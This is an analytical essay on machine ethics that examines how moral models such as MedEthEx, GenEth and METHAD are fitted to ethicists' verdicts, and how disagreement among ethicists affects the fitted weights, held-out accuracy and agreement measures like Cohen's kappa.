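# Fitting Moral Models to Ethicists' Judgments When the Ethicists Disagree

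## How a moral model is fitted to expert judgments

Machine ethics is the part of AI research that tries to build machines whose behaviour towards people is morally acceptable. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed the field in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* and found 49 papers describing 48 such machines. In some, a programmer wrote the moral rules. For others, researchers collect dilemmas and record what ethicists think should happen in each. They then fit a moral value model, a function with adjustable weights or rules that turns the description of a situation into a verdict. To fit the model, a program adjusts these weights or rules until the model's verdicts match the ethicists' as closely as possible.

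Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, point out that ethical situations rarely have an objectively correct solution in the sense that tumour detection does. When software learns to find tumours in images of tissue, pathologists mark each image as healthy or abnormal, and there is a fact for them to get right. But two competent ethicists can know the same facts about a patient and make opposite recommendations. A model that reproduces an ethicist's verdicts may therefore have captured something that moral judges share, or just the views of whoever the researchers happened to ask. The central question is how to tell these apart, and it applies equally to reward models, which learn from human preferences and then score a language model's answers during training.

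### Why learn from cases instead of writing rules

Some researchers have written moral rules by hand instead of fitting a model to judgments. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called Jeremy that implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure minus displeasure. For each person affected, the user enters how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be (from 2 down to −2) and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for each action and recommends the action with the highest total. Most ethicists reject the theory because it can permit killing one person to save five.

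Anderson and her colleagues therefore turned to the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) and his idea of prima facie duties. Such a duty counts in every case it applies to, but other moral considerations can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) illustrates this with someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee and on the way comes across an accident whose victims need first aid. The promise remains a reason to keep walking, even though saving the victims matters more. Ross named five basic duties: keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, returning favours, doing good and not harming. In 1979, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles for medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not harming), respect for the patient's autonomy, and justice.

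Ross held that the right act is the one with the best balance of considerations for it over considerations against it, but he gave those considerations no numerical weights. He thought that the duty not to harm is generally weightier than the duty to do good, and that only a substantial gain justifies breaking a promise, without saying how substantial. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) report in *Deontological ethics* that he denied there was any algorithm for finding the most stringent duty, and thought one can only contemplate the options and the considerations in favour of each.

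Anderson and colleagues think this leaves too much room for rationalising, since people can always decide that the duty favouring what they wanted to do is the strongest one present. They try to derive the missing procedure from cases. They collect dilemmas in which duties conflict but ethicists agree on the answer, let a program find a general principle that covers them, test the principle on further cases, and revise it. The Andersons use the same approach in their later work, including their rule-learning program GenEth. Their project page, *Machine Ethics*, puts "consensus cases" at the first step.

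Ross might have had some sympathy with treating expert judgments as data. He called the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people the data of ethics, just as sense perceptions are the data of a natural science, and he accepted that some of these convictions would turn out to be illusory. Fitting a model applies the analogy literally, with each verdict as one observation. But deriving a formula from those observations goes against what he believed.

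Learning also has a drawback that hand-written rules do not. Vishwanath and Slavkovik write in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025) that rules cannot account for every possible scenario, but that when a system learns its morality from its environment, its designers have no control over what it learns.

### A model with two weights

An invented example shows what fitting involves. A patient objects to a treatment but may not be competent to decide, and the doctors must choose whether to treat anyway.

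A case is a situation like this one with a choice to judge, recorded as numbers that are each the value of a feature. The two features here are the benefit of the treatment and the strength of the patient's refusal, both on a scale from 0 to 5, so (3,1) means a considerable benefit and a mild objection. An ethicist reads each case and gives a verdict, called the label. Labels here are yes or no, though some studies use a number from 0 (against) to 1 (for). The people who supply or check the labels form the panel, which for now has one member.

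The model has one weight for each feature, b for benefit and a for refusal (the a is for autonomy). It returns "treat" when

b × benefit > a × refusal

and otherwise "do not treat", so a tie goes to the patient. The ethicist labels four cases: (3,1) treat, (2,2) do not, (1,0) treat, (4,2) do not. The task is to find values of b and a that give the same four answers.

A model with two weights can be fitted by hand. Only the ratio a/b matters, since doubling both weights changes no verdict. The label on (3,1) requires the ratio to be below 3, the label on (2,2) requires it to be at least 1, and the label on (4,2) requires it to be at least 2. The label on (1,0) requires only that b is positive. Any ratio from 2 up to, but not including, 3 therefore reproduces all the ethicist's labels, so one point of refusal cancels between two and three points of benefit.

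The four labels still allow a range of weights. The weights (10,21) and (10,29) both match every label, but they disagree on a new case (5,2). The first pair gives "treat" (50 against 42) and the second gives "do not treat" (50 against 58). Even when all the labels come from a single judge who never contradicts herself, fitting them perfectly may not determine the model's verdict on a new case.

This model cannot represent some moral views. For example, an ethicist who disregards mild objections but never overrides firm ones would label (1,1) "treat" and (3,3) "do not". The first label requires b to be larger than a and the second requires that it not be, so no pair of weights fits both. For a similar reason, Anderson and colleagues had their program learn logical rules instead of linear weights, which they decided could not express how duties relate to one another.

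### How a genetic algorithm finds the weights

Real models have more than two weights. METHAD, the clinical ethics adviser that Meier and colleagues fitted, has 54 weighted connections, too many to solve for by hand, so they used a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps, recombines and randomly alters the best candidate solutions over many generations.

The program starts with a set of random guesses. Suppose two of them are (b,a) = (2,1) and (1,5). The program scores each candidate with a fitness function, which in this example counts the labels the candidate matches. The first candidate gives too little weight to refusal, so it returns "treat" in all four cases and matches two labels. The second gives refusal too much weight. It doesn't return "treat" even in (3,1), where the objection is mild and the ethicist would treat, and it matches three labels.

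In the selection step that follows, fitter candidates are more likely to become parents, and the program discards many of the rest. Cross-over then combines pieces of the parents into new candidates. Taking b from the first parent and a from the second gives the child (2,5), which matches all four labels. Taking a from the first and b from the second gives (1,1), which matches three.

| Case (benefit, refusal) | First ethicist | Second ethicist | (2,1) | (1,5) | (2,5) | (1,1) |
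|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | treat | treat | treat | do not | treat | treat |
| (2,2) | do not | do not | treat | do not | do not | do not |
| (1,0) | treat | treat | treat | treat | treat | treat |
| (4,2) | do not | treat | treat | do not | do not | treat |
| Matches with first ethicist | | | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Matches with second ethicist | | | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The last step is mutation, in which the program occasionally changes a weight at random, say from (2,5) to (2,4.5). Cross-over can only recombine values from the first guesses, so without mutation the search can get stuck on a mediocre answer. The program repeats scoring, selection, cross-over and mutation until a candidate reaches a preset score or many generations pass without improvement.

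This procedure is not specific to morality. *Optimization of hydropower energy generation by 14 robust evolutionary algorithms* describes the same steps, credits them to Holland, and applies them to power generation. The result's moral content comes entirely from the choice of features, the form of the rule and the labels.

### One label changes the weights

A second ethicist judges the same four cases. She agrees with the first ethicist about the first three, but in (4,2), where the benefit is large and the refusal moderate, she would treat. The last two columns of the table show that the previous winner, (2,5), matches only three of her labels, while its sibling (1,1) matches all four. So (1,1) now wins, although the parents and the algorithm are the same.

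The second ethicist's labels fit any ratio from 1 up to, but not including, 2. The first ethicist's range begins at 2, so the two ranges do not overlap. In one fitted model, a point of refusal cancels two and a half points of benefit, and in the other it cancels exactly one. This large moral difference comes from a single contested label, one that competent judges would not all assign given the same facts.

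Pooling the two ethicists' eight labels does not help much. No weights can match more than seven of them, and (2,5) and (1,1) both match seven, so the search returns one or the other by chance.

The designers could also leave the contested case out. Anderson and colleagues accept a restriction of this kind, writing that a system can learn a principle only to the extent that experts agree on the answers. But training on the three agreed cases allows every ratio from 1 up to 3, which includes both ethicists' weights. If someone later asks about (4,2), the model will still return a verdict, which will depend on where in that range the search happened to stop. To avoid this, the designers have to let the model abstain. Anderson and colleagues suggest that an advisory program can hand difficult decisions back to its human user. Tolmeijer and colleagues caution that abstaining is not morally neutral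 either, because a machine's inaction also has consequences for someone.

### What held-out accuracy measures

Matching the training labels is weak evidence that a model generalises, since a flexible enough model can memorise them. The standard check is held-out accuracy, which is how often the model gives the labelled verdict on cases kept out of training.

Suppose both ethicists label four new cases, (1,1), (4,1), (3,2) and (5,3). The first would treat only in (4,1), and the second would treat in every case except (1,1). The model with weights (2,5), fitted to the first ethicist, gets all four of her labels right, so its held-out accuracy is 100%. The model with weights (1,1), fitted to the second ethicist, also scores 100% on her labels. Each model scores only 50% on the other ethicist's labels.

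Two research teams could therefore each publish a perfect result and have models that disagree on half of the new cases. Held-out accuracy guards well against memorising, but if the held-out labels come from the same panel as the training labels, a high score shows only that the model predicts that panel. Labels from other judges are needed to test whether anyone else would agree.

### Four reasons why two ethicists disagree

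The second ethicist's "treat" on (4,2) could have come about in several ways, and what a researcher should do about it depends on which.

She may have made a slip. She meant "do not treat" and ticked the wrong box. Shown the case again, she would correct it.

The second ethicist may have read the facts differently. The patient was in pain and had never met the doctor he refused, so she might consider his refusal weaker than it looks and record it as 1 instead of 2. The first ethicist's weights applied to (4,1) give "treat", since 8 is more than 5. The two ethicists can therefore have identical moral views and still give opposite verdicts, in which case they would agree once they settled the facts.

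Or she may weigh the considerations differently, as in the worked example, where she accepts that the benefit is 4 and the refusal 2 and thinks that much benefit is enough. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020), a paper on Beauchamp and Childress's principles, describes balancing as determining the relative weight of conflicting principles. It argues that this requires a theory of what is good for people, which the principles do not supply. If that is right, ethicists with different ideas of a good life will tend to put different weights on the same principles, and learning more facts about the patient may not bring them to agree.

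Finally, she may count something that the first ethicist does not, such as whether the patient has small children. The model has no feature for children. If she gives opposite labels to two patients who both score (4,2), one a parent and one not, no weights can match both labels. Worse, because fitting can adjust only the weights on the features the model has, her concern for the children may show up as a lower regard for refusals.

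Philosophers have had this last kind of dispute for a long time. Ross imagined that keeping a promise to Edward would produce 100 units of good, while breaking it would produce 101 units for James. Ideal utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most good of all kinds, have to favour James. Ross thought this plainly wrong, because the promise is a reason in itself. Even Ross's sympathisers disagree about his list of duties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of them, David Phillips, would remove the duty not to harm.

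Of these four, only slips resemble random noise, meaning label errors that follow no pattern. Adding judges reduces the effect of noise on the majority verdict. If each judge independently slips on one case in ten, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time with three judges and 0.9% with five. A different reading of the facts, a different weight or an additional consideration comes from the judge's outlook, so it recurs in similar cases and is shared by judges with the same outlook. Suppose that 60% of competent ethicists would leave the patient in (4,2) untreated and 40% would treat. A large panel drawn at random from this population will almost always return "do not treat", so the label will look clean even though 40% of competent ethicists reject it. If the researchers recruit from one hospital or one philosophy department, the majority may well favor treatment.

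A label does not show why an expert chose it, but discussion helps, because it tends to clear up slips and misread facts first. In a survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, two philosophers and a computer scientist sorted papers by the ethical theory that each paper's system implements, and discussed their disagreements over several rounds. Four papers were still in dispute at the end, and the team labelled them "Ambiguous". They were classifying papers rather than judging right and wrong, but a yes/no moral label leaves out the option they used.

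### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually report how much judges agree as a single number. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases that two judges label the same way. The two ethicists agree on three of the original four cases, or 75%.

Some of that agreement would arise even if they labelled blindly. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for it:

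kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each judge uses each label. The first ethicist chose "treat" in two cases out of four (0.5) and the second in three out of four (0.75). If their choices were independent, both would choose "treat" in 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 of cases and both would choose "do not" in 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so they would agree half of the time. Their observed agreement is 0.75, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Four cases are far too few for a reliable estimate.

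Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict dominates. Two judges who each choose "treat" nine times in ten will agree on 82% of cases by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 82% agreement between them gives a kappa of zero. A dominant verdict can also inflate held-out accuracy. A model that ignores the features and returns "treat" for every patient matches three of the second ethicist's four fresh labels.

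Kappa does not separate the four sources of disagreement, though. In the example it would be 0.5 whether the second ethicist ticked the wrong box or holds a considered view about how much a refusal should count. A researcher can partly separate the sources by giving the same judge the same case again some weeks later, and by asking for reasons. Most slips will not recur, but a label that reflects a considered view should, and the judge's labels on similar cases should lean the same way.

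## Rules learned from ethicists' verdicts

MedEthEx, which Anderson and colleagues described in 2006, was one of the first programs to learn a moral rule from ethicists' verdicts. It advises on a single kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused the treatment a doctor recommended, and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

The team chose medicine partly because they thought biomedical ethicists agree with one another more than ethicists in other applied fields do. They based the verdicts on a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock about making decisions for other people, and on the views of the ethicist on their own team. They write that this ethicist's views reflect a general consensus.

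### Turning a refusal into numbers

MedEthEx uses three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles (non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy) and treats each as a duty. Each action gets one integer per duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction, so an action is represented by a list of three numbers.

In the first training case, a patient with a probably fatal infection refuses an antibiotic that is almost certain to cure him, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. Trying again to persuade him scores (2,2,−1), since it could prevent severe harm and greatly improve his life but does not go along with his wishes. Accepting the refusal scores (−2,−2,2). The last number is 2 because the doctor believes the decision is fully autonomous. If the patient had been acting on false information or out of depression, it would be 1.

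The ethicists' verdict is to accept. The program subtracts the worse action's numbers from the better one's, which gives (−4,−4,3). This is a positive example, which must satisfy the learned rule. Swapping the two actions gives the negative example (4,4,−3), which must not satisfy it. The training set consists of four such cases and their reversals.

| The patient refuses | Verdict | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
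|---|---|---|---|---|
| a life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| a drug that would only ease a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours about its safety | accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he has convinced himself he is free of cancer | try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, probably out of depression | try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

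### Inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a machine learning technique that searches for logical rules that cover every positive example of a relation and no negative one. The relation here is "the first action is ethically preferable to the second". Each clause of the rule sets a minimum for each of the three differences, and a comparison satisfies the clause if it meets all three minimums.

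The search starts with the most general clause, in which every minimum is −4. All eight examples satisfy it, so under it each action counts as better than the other. The program then raises the minimums until the clause covers no negative examples. The autonomy differences in the four negative examples are −3, −2, 2 and 2, so an autonomy minimum of 3 excludes them all, but it also excludes every positive example except the antibiotic case. The program keeps this clause and starts another with every minimum at −4. It raises these minimums until the new clause covers no negative examples but still covers at least one of the remaining positive ones. It keeps adding clauses until every positive example satisfies one of them.

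MedEthEx ended up with four clauses:

| Built to cover | Non-maleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| the antibiotic case | any value | any value | 3 |
| the virus case | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| the chemotherapy case | 1 | any value | −2 |
| the surgery case | any value | 3 | −2 |

An action is preferable if the comparison satisfies any one clause. As Anderson and colleagues put it, a healthcare worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any violation of non-maleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

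Two of the cases show why the team gave up on linear weights. If the weights are n, b and a, in the order of the columns, the antibiotic verdict requires 3a to be greater than 4n + 4b. The chemotherapy verdict requires n + b to be greater than a, so 4n + 4b must be greater than 4a. Together, the verdicts require 3a to be greater than 4a, which is impossible if a is positive.

However, part of this problem comes from the scoring. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores 2 for autonomy, only one point more than accepting a partly autonomous one. If it scored 6, the weights n = 1.1, b = 0.6 and a = 1 would reproduce MedEthEx's verdict in every case the scheme can describe. So whether morality looks too complicated for weights depends on the scores the researchers assigned, as well as on what the ethicists think.

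### What four verdicts leave open

The scheme allows 18 cases (two levels of autonomy, three of harm and three of lost benefit). Only four have labels, but the learned rule gives a verdict in all 18. Much of this extrapolation is safe. If a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal even when the patient will probably die, she should also accept one when less is at stake, which settles eight more cases.

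The phrase "any violation of non-maleficence" is less well supported. It comes from the chemotherapy case, where the patient would suffer some harm and also lose some benefit, and none of the four cases involves harm alone.

A different rule fits the same verdicts. The harm and the lost benefit are each scored from 0 to 2, and a refusal that is not fully autonomous is challenged when the two scores add up to at least 2. The virus case scores 1 and the chemotherapy and surgery cases score 2, as the verdicts require. This rule gives the two duties equal weight. It differs from MedEthEx's rule in only one of the 18 cases, where a refusal that is not fully autonomous leads to some harm and no lost benefit.

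The four verdicts fit the even-handed rule as well as they fit the principle that Anderson and colleagues' program learned, which gives non-maleficence more weight than beneficence. One more label would have decided between the two rules. The priority of non-maleficence comes from the program's bias towards restricting as few duties as possible, which the team acknowledges. Yet they write that the principle supports Ross's view that non-maleficence carries more weight, and so treat the priority as something the program found in the ethicists' intuitions.

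### GenEth

*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) discusses MedEthEx alongside two later systems that also use ILP, EthEl and GenEth. It describes EthEl as an eldercare system whose main purpose is to remind patients to take their medication. GenEth is meant for any domain.

Unlike MedEthEx, which had a fixed list of duties, GenEth begins with none. Anderson and Anderson (2014) explain in *GenEth* that an ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter, says how strongly each is present and states which action is preferable. The program infers a duty to maximise or minimise each feature and runs the same kind of search as before. They chose ILP partly because it works with very few examples, which is all they expect anyone looking for consensus in ethics to normally have. ILP also lets a user trace each clause back to the cases behind it. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical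 Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that GenEth can explain a choice by stating how the two options compared on each feature and citing the principle.

Their main example is a car that can take control from a driver who is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something. Six cases produced a principle with five clauses. Under one clause, the car should take over if doing so better prevents imminent harm to people. Under another, it should stop a driver from speeding unless stopping them might cause such harm. The exception comes from a case in which a driver is rushing a passenger to hospital.

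A program that uses five clauses for six cases, or four for four as in MedEthEx, is almost guaranteed to fit its training labels perfectly, because it can add a clause for each case and will fail only if the verdicts conflict. The evidence for these principles therefore has to come from people who did not supply the labels.

### The panel test

Anderson and Anderson looked for that evidence with an "Ethical Turing Test." This variant of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. Five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminding, treatment reconsideration (MedEthEx's dilemma), search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) agreed with GenEth's.

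Seventeen of the 28 questions were training cases, where agreement shows that the panel accepts the labels. Only the other 11 test the rule on new cases. More importantly, one of the five panel members was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The four outside members agreed in 95 of 112 answers (85%), with individual scores from 75% to 89%.

A majority of the five ethicists agreed with GenEth on every question. Anderson and Anderson take this to show a consensus, but I think their published counts suggest weaker agreement.

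GenEth reports 17 dissenting answers spread over 11 of its 28 questions, with dissenters never in the majority. Six of those questions must therefore have had two dissenters each, and the other five had one. The project's own ethicist never dissented, so the four outside ethicists must have split two against two on the six with two dissenters. Without the project's ethicist, those six questions would have had no majority.

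The panel disagreed most about treatment reconsideration. Anderson and Anderson respond that autonomous systems are less likely to operate in this domain because it is ethically sensitive. But MedEthEx was built for this dilemma, and its field was chosen partly because the ethicists in it were supposed to agree.

They also expect agreement to rise if they reword the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly. Agreement may well rise if the dissenters had misread the facts. But a question that mentions only the features GenEth uses also discourages ethicists from considering anything GenEth leaves out.

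### When two verdicts contradict each other

Suppose two ethicists judge the case that separates the two rules above, where a partly autonomous refusal leads to some harm and no lost benefit. One would try again and the other would accept the refusal, so (2,0,−2) is both a positive and a negative example. No set of minimums can both include and exclude it. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) point out that someone has to remove such inconsistencies before ILP can start, whereas their model, which weighs reasons numerically, can learn from inconsistent data.

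GenEth uses contradictions to improve its description of the cases. If two cases are described as having the same features to the same degree but get opposite verdicts, and both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in a way the description misses. The ethicist then has to add a feature or widen a scale.

In one of the driving cases, a driver steers around an object into a clear lane, and the car should leave her in control. In another, a driver is heading for a pedestrian without braking, and the car should take over. Taking over reduces driver autonomy by two points in both cases, so without a feature for imminent harm, the numbers for the two cases would be contradictory.

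This is a sensible way to treat two situations that one ethicist judges differently. It doesn't help when two ethicists judge the same patient differently because they weigh harm differently, since the only thing that distinguishes the two verdicts is who gave them. Anderson and Anderson say that GenEth then shows whether the dispute is about features, degrees or relative weights, so that the ethicists can discuss it. If they still disagree, the case cannot go into the training set.

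Adding features is also risky. Any two real situations differ in some way, so a team can always find a feature that removes a contradiction, whether or not that feature matters morally.

### Keeping machines to agreed cases

The Andersons defend leaving out contested cases as a matter of policy. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), they assert that machines should not make decisions where ethicists currently lack consensus. They expect this to rule out little, because they think people will agree more easily on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat each other. The later journal article, *GenEth* (2018), again predicts consensus in many of the areas where autonomous systems are likely to work. The Inquirer opinion piece *The promise of ethical machines* gives a more practical reason, warning of a backlash against all autonomous machines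 if some act where ethicists disagree. Some builders of language-model datasets have similarly filtered out ambiguous items.

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, reply that this leaves the system without guidance where professional intuitions diverge. Like Tolmeijer and colleagues, they point out that not choosing is itself a choice. If a patient refuses a drug, for example, a reminder system either notifies the nurse or doesn't. They add that the Andersons had presented machine ethics as a way to make breakthroughs on dilemmas that human ethicists cannot resolve, but a system trained only on resolved dilemmas seems unlikely to make such breakthroughs.

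An adviser such as MedEthEx can hand a hard case back to the doctor, but she probably consulted it because the case was hard. It would also have to recognise contested cases, and cases on which the ethicists agree contain no examples of these. MedEthEx's rule returns a confident verdict on the case that its four labels leave open. As a possible remedy, Anderson and Anderson's 2014 paper mentions attaching a probability to each clause, based on the size of the majority behind its training cases. That would keep some of the disagreement in the model.

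Hooker and Kim's other objections are weaker. They doubt that ethicists' intuitions are better than anyone else's, but concede in a footnote that the review they cite studied whether ethicists act consistently with their beliefs and did not test their intuitions directly. They also argue that the Andersons' system would need an enormous penalty for violating one person's autonomy when thousands of others stand to benefit. That would be true of a system that adds up scores, but MedEthEx's first clause lets full autonomy prevail whatever the other two numbers are.

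They instead propose deriving rules from a requirement of consistency: the reasons for an action must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. This removes the need to ask ethicists about cases. But ethicists also disagree about Kantian theories like this one, so a designer who adopts it takes a side in that disagreement before considering any cases.

Meier and colleagues object that the agreed cases cover too little. MedEthEx handles one type of dilemma, and they note that the law already protects a patient's right to refuse treatment when he is fully able to decide. The dilemma is not quite as easy as they suggest, because that right doesn't settle whether a doctor may try once more to persuade him. But they are right that hospitals face many other kinds of dilemma, often with much more controversial solutions. They also argue that ILP struggles when the data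 is not clear-cut.

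## A clinical ethics adviser fitted by a genetic algorithm

METHAD, the Medical Ethics Advisor that Meier and colleagues built, covers a wider range of dilemmas than MedEthEx. The user enters details about a patient and a proposed treatment, and the program returns a number from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour). The training cases involve pregnancies, sick children, patients who left written instructions, and patients who ask for treatment that will probably achieve nothing. METHAD advises only on whether to start, continue or stop a treatment, so it doesn't cover many other questions people bring to clinical ethicists.

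In *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*, the companion paper for engineers, Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022) report that the model approximates their ethicists' answers "fairly well" and is highly interpretable. The strength of both claims depends on where the answers came from and how tightly they constrain the model's weights.

### A network of named concepts

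METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of named concepts joined by weighted links. Each concept is a node with a value between 0 and 1. The weight of a link, usually between −1 and 1, sets how strongly one concept raises or lowers the value of another. For example, a patient's capacity to consent raises the value of the autonomy node, while a loss of quality of life lowers the value of the non-maleficence node.

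The nodes all update together, step by step. At each step, a node adds up the values of the nodes that feed it, each multiplied by the weight of its link, and an S-shaped function squeezes the total back into the range from 0 to 1:

new value = S(w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + …)

S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kx))

Here the v's are the current values of the nodes that feed into this one, the w's are the weights of their links, and k sets how steep the curve is. S is the logistic function, a common choice for such maps. Some versions also add the node's own previous value to the sum. S(0) is 0.5, so a node whose inputs are all zero settles halfway between 0 and 1. Updating ends when the values stop changing, and the output node's final value is the recommendation.

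A made-up map with four nodes shows how this works. Two are input nodes, which stay at the values the user enters. Here both are 1, meaning that the treatment's benefit is enormous and that a fully competent patient refuses it. The refusal node feeds into an autonomy node with weight 0.8. The benefit and autonomy nodes feed into the recommendation node with weights 0.5 and −0.9. The steepness k is 5, and the autonomy and recommendation nodes start at 0.

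| Step | Autonomy | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

In the first step, the benefit reaches the recommendation node directly and raises it to 0.92. The refusal has to pass through the autonomy node, so it arrives one step later and lowers the recommendation to 0.13, where it stays.

Meier and colleagues published a similar curve for a competent patient who refuses a life-saving treatment. It spikes early because of the medical benefit, but only its final value is advice, and that advice is not to treat. Their caption describes METHAD as first calculating the benefit and then figuring in the refusal, which makes it sound like an ethicist thinking the case over. In the invented map, though, the order depends only on how many links separate each input from the output.

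METHAD has 21 nodes and 54 of the 420 possible links between them, so the team had effectively set the other 366 to zero before fitting began. The ethicists advised on which concepts to include and which to connect, and the programmers encoded their advice. These choices matter morally because fitting the model to labels cannot add weight to a link that was left out.

*FCMpy* (Mkhitaryan, Giabbanelli and colleagues, 2021), a software package for building fuzzy cognitive maps, can set the link weights either by converting experts' qualitative descriptions into numbers or by fitting the weights with a learning algorithm. For METHAD, the experts drew the map and a genetic algorithm set the weights. The algorithm compares complete sets of link weights and favors those whose outputs come closest to the labels.

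### Twenty questions about the patient

The user answers up to twenty questions. The first ones cover the patient's current health and what would happen without the treatment, because an extra month of life may mean much more to one patient than to another.

For beneficence, the user of METHAD enters the expected gains in life expectancy and quality of life and how likely each gain is. A slider records how the patient values a longer life against a better one. For non-maleficence, the user enters possible losses in the same way, along with the patient's willingness to take the risk. For autonomy, the user rates the patient's decisional capacity on four levels, from not capable to fully capable, and enters whether the patient is of age. If capacity is impaired, the user also enters how well an advance directive fits the situation and how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes. When nobody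 knows what the patient wants, the recommendation is supposed to depend only on benefits and harms.

These inputs cannot all have their own nodes, because the three principles and the output take up at least four of the 21. Presumably some inputs, such as the size of a gain and its likelihood, are merged before they enter the map.

Several of the answers are themselves judgments. Meier and colleagues note that outsiders often underestimate the quality of life of people with disabilities. For the training set, the team read each published case and chose the values, so the model receives only one reading of each case, and any dispute about the facts is removed before the search starts. People who already know a case's recommended solution may also score the patient in a way that makes that solution look natural.

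### Why justice is missing

METHAD uses the same three principles as MedEthEx and omits the fourth, justice. For Beauchamp and Childress, justice requires distributing healthcare resources fairly, but the principle does not determine what counts as fair. Meier and colleagues distinguish four families of theories of justice and find no consensus on which should guide medicine. Libertarians stress individual freedom, communitarians the welfare of the community, egalitarians equal access, and utilitarians the greatest total well-being.

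Health systems differ in the same way. The British National Health Service tries to get the most quality-adjusted life years for its money, while the United States has traditionally left individuals to protect their own health. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries published noticeably different guidelines for allocating intensive-care beds. Even designers who agreed on a theory would have to choose among many ways of calculating fairness. The team didn't want to build such political assumptions into a pilot study, so METHAD judges each patient in isolation and leaves questions of cost to the user.

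Leaving out justice because it is disputed was reasonable, but the other three principles don't meet that standard either. There is also a dispute about how much benefit outweighs a refusal, yet the team gave each case one label and used the search to find a single answer.

Leaving out the node also doesn't remove justice from the labels. A committee may decide to end a hopeless treatment partly because another patient needs the bed. With no node for the other patient, the search can only fit the verdict by adjusting the weights on benefit, harm or autonomy. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and Meier and colleagues warn of it with a different example. If METHAD had no input for losses in quality of life, it would learn to recommend any treatment that the patient accepts and that lengthens life enough, however painful. They believe that distributive justice plays little part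 in most individual cases, which would limit the bias.

### Whose verdicts the labels record

The team took the labels from cases that had come before clinical ethics committees. They rejected court judgments because courts weigh matters irrelevant to ethics, and public surveys because a survey cannot convey all the detail of a real case. To reduce regional influence, they drew the cases from seven published collections instead of from their own hospital's committee.

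The collections date from 1989 to 2017, and many of the cases come with a preferred solution. For cases without one, the institute's ethics team specified which decision clinical ethics committees would "most likely take". The training set therefore mixes two kinds of label, and Meier and colleagues do not report how many of each it contains.

A textbook solution is its author's opinion, perhaps one chosen to teach students a lesson, whereas a predicted committee verdict is a forecast of what other people would decide. An ethicist who thinks doctors should respect a fifteen-year-old's refusal of treatment may still expect a committee to override it, and would then have to enter "treat".

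Forecasts also hide disagreement, as majority labels do. If ethicists know that most committees would not treat a certain patient, they should all predict "do not treat", regardless of their own views or how large a minority of committees would treat.

Forecasts suit METHAD's stated goal of replicating the recommendations that ethics committees typically issue. But showing that it meets this goal would require comparing the forecasts with real committees' decisions, and the main article contains no such comparison. Later descriptions blur the distinction between forecasts and judgments. Hein and colleagues call the labels answers from the team's ethicists. *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) defines METHAD's accuracy as agreement with human ethicists' judgments of the same dilemmas.

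The main article also doesn't report how often the ethicists agreed with one another, so it is hard to judge whether the model's accuracy is good. A model that matches the labels in 75% of cases does nearly as well as a second ethicist would if two clinical ethicists agree on about 80% of such cases, but far worse if they agree on 95%.

The labels can take intermediate values, such as the ethicists' judgment of 0.6 in one of the article's examples. This could mean that every ethicist leaned slightly towards treatment, or that three out of five were firmly in favour. The article does not explain how the team set intermediate labels, so a user who sees an output of 0.6 can't tell whether experts are unsure or divided.

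### What 75% means

The database has 69 cases. To test the model on cases it had not seen, Meier and colleagues used three-fold cross-validation. They split the data three times, each time training on two thirds of the cases and testing on the rest, and kept the mix of case types the same in the training and test sets. Because a genetic algorithm starts from random guesses, they trained ten models for each split and averaged the results.

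The outputs differed from the labels by 0.11 on average in training and by 0.23 in testing. For a yes/no comparison, an output of 0.5 or more counted as approval, and the models agreed with 92% of the training labels and 75% of the test labels. This comparison does not reflect the size of an error, so an output of 0.45 counts as wrong if the label is 0.6, while 0.55 counts as right if the label is 1.

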